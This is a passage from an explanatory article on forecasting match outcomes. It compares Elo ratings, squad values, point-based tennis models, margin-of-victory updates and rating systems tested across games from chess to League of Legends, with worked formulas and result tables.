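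The equal average was best on both measures. Its RPS was 0.0030 lower than Elo's, with an interval from 0.0001 to 0.0059. The benefit could therefore be almost zero, or larger than the one Koopman and Lit found from using goals. The average wasn't significantly better than squad value alone (p = 0.50). Estimating the weights from earlier forecasts didn't help, probably because only 238 to 476 matches were available.

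Averaging two forecasts can't remove an error they share. The equal average underestimated the home side's chance of winning in every probability band. In the 172 matches where it gave the home side a 20–40% chance, it predicted that 31% would be home wins, but 38% were.

The study is also a limited test of outside information because it uses each squad's value from the previous season, so a player who joins in the summer doesn't count towards the new club's value until a year later. Up-to-date values might improve the forecasts, but so might Elo ratings that change after every match. An earlier study by Peeters found that Transfermarkt values forecast national-team matches better than Elo did. National teams play less often than clubs, so their results provide less information and squad values can add more.

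## Do the findings hold in other sports and games?

In football, goals gave forecasters a small advantage over results alone. Chess has no score beyond the result. In other sports and games, the size of the advantage may differ, because a points margin in basketball, a count of service points in tennis and a gold lead in a video game carry different amounts of information about who is stronger.

### What replaces the goal model

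Basketball teams score so many points that a forecaster doesn't need a table of every possible scoreline. The final margin adds up many small contributions, so it roughly follows a normal distribution. If the expected margin is m and its standard deviation is σ, then

probability of winning = Φ(m/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. With a standard deviation of 12 points, a team that expects to win by 5 has a 66% chance of winning. American football margins are also roughly normal, although they cluster at values such as 3 and 7 because of how teams score.

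Moreland and Superdock (2018) stay closer to Elo. They redefine a win, for example as winning by more than seven points, and create a separate rating for each margin. Together, these ratings can describe the whole range of possible margins.

Under the normal model, knowing only who won an even game provides 2/π, or 64%, of the information that the margin provides about the gap in strength. This falls to 60% if one side is a 5-point favourite and 44% if one side is a 12-point favourite. The equivalent figure for an even football match was 77%, partly because a draw is a third possible result. Margins should therefore, in theory, help more in basketball than goals do in football, although very large margins in both sports are less reliable than the formula assumes.

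Races need a different model. Holý and Černý use one in which each competitor's chance of finishing first is proportional to a strength. The same rule then gives each remaining competitor's chance of finishing second. If three runners have strengths of 3, 2 and 1, they finish in that order with probability 3/6 × 2/3, or one third.

### From a point to a match in tennis

In tennis, the standard point-based model gives each player a fixed chance of winning a point on their own serve and assumes that points are independent. The scoring rules then determine the chance of winning a game, a set and the match. For example, a player at deuce must get two points ahead to win the game, and a server who wins each point with probability p does so with probability p²/(p² + (1 − p)²).

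Suppose player A wins 65% of points on serve and player B wins 63%. A then wins 83.0% of service games and B wins 79.5%. The small advantage grows at each stage:

| Stage | Player A's chance of winning |
|---|---|
| One point, averaged over both players' serves | 51.0% |
| One set | 56.6% |
| Best-of-three match | 59.9% |
| Best-of-five match | 62.2% |

Errors grow in the same way. If a player has served 80 points in each of 20 matches, the observed success rate has a standard error of 1.2 percentage points from luck alone. An error of that size would change the forecast for a best-of-three match by about six percentage points. The forecaster also has to estimate how well both players return.

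The independence assumption is only an approximation. According to *A Unified Server Quality Metric for Tennis* (2026), later models forecast live matches better by letting the chance of winning a point depend on the state of the match.

### Eleven models on one tennis season

Kovalchik (2016), in *Searching for the GOAT of tennis win prediction*, compared 11 published forecasting models on 2,395 men's matches from 2014. Most of the models used one year of earlier data. The Elo system came from FiveThirtyEight, a data-journalism website, and its K-factor falls as a player gains experience:

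K = 250 / (matches played + 5)^0.4

This gives a K of 131 for a newcomer, 39 after 100 matches and 21 after 500, so rating updates shrink as a player plays more matches, much as they do in Glicko.

| Forecaster | Correct picks | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| Points: average success on serve | 63% | 0.67 |
| Points: detailed serve statistics | 64% | 0.68 |
| Points: record against common opponents | 63% | 0.66 |
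| Points: adjusted for opponents' strength | 67% | 0.63 |
| Bradley–Terry model of games won | 62% | 0.67 |
| Official rankings | 67% | 0.60 |
| Elo, about one year of results | 67% | 0.60 |
| Elo, whole careers | 70% | 0.59 |
| Bookmakers | 72% | 0.55 |

The higher-ranked player won 68.1% of the matches. Giving that player a 68.1% chance every time would have had a log loss of 0.626. Three of the four point-based models did clearly worse than that, and the best one did about the same.

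With about one year of results, Elo's log loss is 0.03 lower than that of the best point-based model. Kovalchik reports no paired test, but this lead is probably not luck. Even if the two models' log losses typically differed by 0.3 in a single match, the standard error of the average difference over 2,395 matches would be only about 0.006.

The three weaker point-based models also predicted 11–13% too few wins for higher-ranked players. Kovalchik suggests that the independence assumption might be the cause. Inadequate adjustment for opponents seems more likely, because the opponent-adjusted model made the same assumption but predicted only 2% too few wins.

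The Bradley–Terry model did badly for a different reason. Kovalchik estimated players' strengths from games won and lost, then used the probability of winning a game as the probability of winning the match. A player who wins 55% of games should win far more than 55% of matches, but the model gave higher-ranked players an average chance of only about 54%. Its log loss is therefore little guide to the value of counting games. This error wouldn't change which player the model picked to win, but its picks were also worse than Elo's. The model estimated strengths separately for each surface, which left fewer matches for each estimate.

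A later point-based model came close to the accuracy of the career-based Elo system. *A point-based Bayesian hierarchical model to predict the outcome of tennis matches* (Ingram, 2019) describes a model in which each player's serving and returning skills change over time and vary by surface. The model shares information between players and surfaces, so it can make reasonable estimates from few matches. It correctly predicted 68.8% of winners in the same 2014 season, compared with 66.3% for earlier point-based models. The poor results reported in 2016 therefore came largely from how the earlier models estimated serving strength.

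### Adding the margin to tennis Elo

Kovalchik next put the margin into Elo, in a method that reached a journal in 2020. The post *Player Ratings Tables Go Live!* (2019) describes the preferred version, which predicts both the margin and the winner from the rating gap. The rating then changes by

K₁ × (actual margin − expected margin) + K₂ × (actual result − expected result)

Suppose K₁ is 2, K₂ is 20, and a favourite with a 76% chance of winning is expected to finish four games ahead. Winning 7–6, 7–6 gives a margin of only two games, so the favourite's rating rises by just 0.8 points (−4 for the margin and +4.8 for the win). Winning 6–2, 6–2 adds 12.8 points.

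Kovalchik tested five kinds of margin on men's tennis matches from 2016 to 2018. Four gave a better log loss than ordinary Elo, and the difference in games won did well at every level of tournament. The difference in sets won made the forecasts worse. Kovalchik argues that it adds little information beyond the result, so the system in effect counts the same evidence twice and becomes overconfident. The post shows these scores only in charts and gives no confidence intervals, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. But the improvement is consistent with the football evidence that margins help when the update compares the actual margin with a predicted one.

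Elo also needs adjustments for match length and surface, which a point-based model makes more naturally. In an example from Tennis Abstract's *An Introduction to Tennis Elo*, a player with an 81.4% chance of winning over three sets has an 86.7% chance over five. To account for surface, Tennis Abstract keeps an overall rating for each player and separate ones for hard, clay and grass courts. Dominic Thiem's overall rating was 2066, but his grass rating was 1602.

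A forecaster can combine the two approaches by using Elo to set the chances of winning a point. Xie and Muppidi (2026), in *Forecasting the Winner of a Live Tennis Match*, did this for 975 Grand Slam matches from 2023 and 2024. For forecasts made a quarter of the way through, their rule raises a player's chance of winning a service point by 1.3 percentage points for each 100 points of rating advantage, and lowers the opponent's by the same amount. These forecasts had the following accuracy:

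| Information used | Correct picks |
|---|---|
| Current score only | 68.5% |
| Score and live statistics, without Elo | 69.4% |
| Score and Elo | 75.8% |
| Score, Elo and success on serve so far | 75.6% |
| All of these, combined by machine learning | 76.1% |

The last version beat the simple Elo version by only about three matches. Success on serve added nothing at this stage, because each player had served only about 23 points. In the best-fitting version, a player would have had to serve 640 points before the live record counted as much as the Elo estimate. These forecasts were made during matches, so the percentages aren't comparable with Kovalchik's.

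### Ratings in eight games

Tang and colleagues, who rejected the Bradley–Terry model on all eight of their datasets, compared rating systems on a much wider range of games, from chess to the strategy video game StarCraft. All the systems used only results, not scores, even in tennis and Scrabble, so the study doesn't test whether using scores improves forecasts.

Two of the systems can represent cycles, which Elo cannot. The pairwise system records how often each player has beaten each particular opponent. The vector system gives each player two lists of four numbers, u and v, and calculates the log-odds that player i beats player j as

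uᵢ·vⱼ − uⱼ·vᵢ

With one number in each list, each player can be drawn as an arrow on a flat page, and is the favourite against any opponent whose arrow lies less than half a turn anticlockwise from their own. Three arrows spaced equally around a circle therefore form a cycle, with each player favoured over the next one anticlockwise. If every v equals 1, the formula reduces to uᵢ − uⱼ, which is ordinary Elo.

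The table shows the average log loss for each system. A constant forecast of 50% scores 0.693.

| Dataset | Games per player | Elo | Glicko | TrueSkill | Vector | Pairwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft | 39 | 0.5713 | 0.5689 | 0.5828 | 0.5832 | 0.6753 |
| Renju (a board game) | 50 | 0.6039 | 0.6100 | 0.5995 | 0.6109 | 0.6688 |
| Tennis | 53 | 0.6242 | 0.6232 | 0.6209 | 0.6365 | 0.6820 |
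| Go | 60 | 0.6443 | 0.6375 | 0.6321 | 0.6372 | – |
| Chess | 125 | 0.6391 | 0.6349 | 0.6308 | 0.6387 | – |
| Scrabble | 201 | 0.6730 | 0.6766 | 0.6756 | 0.6787 | 0.6894 |
| Hearthstone (a card game) | 4,626 | 0.6898 | 0.6893 | 0.6894 | 0.6847 | 0.6853 |
| Language models | 23,157 | 0.6607 | 0.6602 | 0.6611 | 0.6611 | 0.6619 |

The pairwise system shows why flexible models do badly when players have few games each. The tennis data contain only 190,230 matches among 7,245 players, who could form about 26 million pairs. Most pairs have never met, so the system gives each player a 50% chance. It starts every pair with ten imaginary games split evenly, so even after three straight wins over the same opponent, a player's chance rises only to 62%. Elo also uses both players' matches against other opponents.

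The vector system has the same problem in a milder form, because it has to learn eight numbers per player instead of one.

In Hearthstone, where the "players" are 27 types of card deck with an average of about 178 games for every possible pair, the vector and pairwise systems both beat Elo. More data helped in Go, where the vector system finished ahead of Elo once Tang and colleagues kept only players with thousands of games. But more data doesn't help if there is little extra structure to find. The language models had even more comparisons per pair, but the best vector ratings chosen with hindsight fitted hardly better than the best Elo ratings.

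In chess and Go, Glicko and TrueSkill both beat Elo. One reason may be that Tang and colleagues used a K-factor for Elo that shrank as the total number of games grew. Elo therefore made only small updates to the ratings of newcomers who joined late, whereas Glicko and TrueSkill give newcomers large updates. Kovalchik's version of Elo avoids this problem because its K depends on each player's own experience.

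Tang and colleagues tuned each system on the same games they used to score it, so the smallest differences may not be reliable. The chess figures also measure only how well each system predicts the expected score. A drawn game adds at least 0.693 to the total whatever the forecast, so these figures can't show whether a system predicts draws well.

### When the margin repeats the result

League of Legends is a video game in which two teams of five try to destroy each other's base. It has no draws, and its margins include differences in gold, kills and destroyed towers. Guan and Tung used 5,135 professional games from 2024 to 2026 to test whether these margins improve forecasts.

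Their preferred model uses only past results to estimate each team's stable strength and recent form. The alternative model estimates strength from a mix of the result (50%), gold (25%), kills (15%) and towers (10%). The score below is the squared error of the win probability, so a constant 50% forecast scores 0.25.

| Test | Results only | Results and margins | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted once, 912 later games | 0.2261 | 0.2274 | 0.32 |
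| Refitted before each of 4,605 games | 0.2208 | 0.2210 | 0.80 |

The models also differ in how they produce probabilities, so Guan and Tung ran a more controlled test that kept the first model and changed only its measure of recent form. On the 912 games, adding the three margins changed the score from 0.2261 to 0.2262, and using ten statistics gave 0.2273. None of these differences was significant.

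One explanation may be that the margins add little information beyond who won. The final gold difference has a correlation of 0.93 with winning, so the result accounts for 86% of its variation, compared with only 64% for the margin in the normal model of an even basketball game. This can't be the whole explanation, because the ten statistics also included the gold difference after 15 minutes, which has a correlation of only 0.48 with winning, and it didn't produce a clear improvement either.

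In the larger test, the difference between the two main models is uncertain by roughly ±0.0015, so margins could still provide a small benefit. How the model represents strength mattered much more. A model with recent form but no stable strength scored 0.2382 on the 912 games, 0.0121 worse than the preferred model. The prediction market Polymarket forecast better than either main model.

### Draws and the length of the season

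Like goals in football, margins should help most when a forecaster has seen few games. Imagine a league in which teams' true strengths have a standard deviation of 5 points and the margin of a single game has a standard deviation of 12. If opponents' strengths are known and nothing changes over time, using margins instead of results would improve log loss by roughly these amounts:

| Games already played by each team | Improvement in log loss |
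|---|---|
| 10 | 0.012 |
| 17 (an NFL regular season) | 0.010 |
| 82 (an NBA regular season) | 0.004 |

With more games, luck in the results averages out, so margins of victory add less information. But real teams change, so a forecaster can't rely fully on old games, and the benefit of using margins should shrink more slowly than the table suggests.

Draws affect the comparison too. Tennis and League of Legends have none, so a rating system doesn't need a draw formula and a count-based model loses one of its advantages. Chess has many draws but no margin from which to estimate their probability, so forecasters need a rating system with a good draw formula, preferably one that gives strong players a higher chance of drawing.

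American football should be one of the best sports for a margin-based model, because it has a short season, very few draws and margins that carry much more information than the result. Adapting Koopman and Lit's association football experiment to American football, with the same updating method for margins and results, would test this prediction directly.
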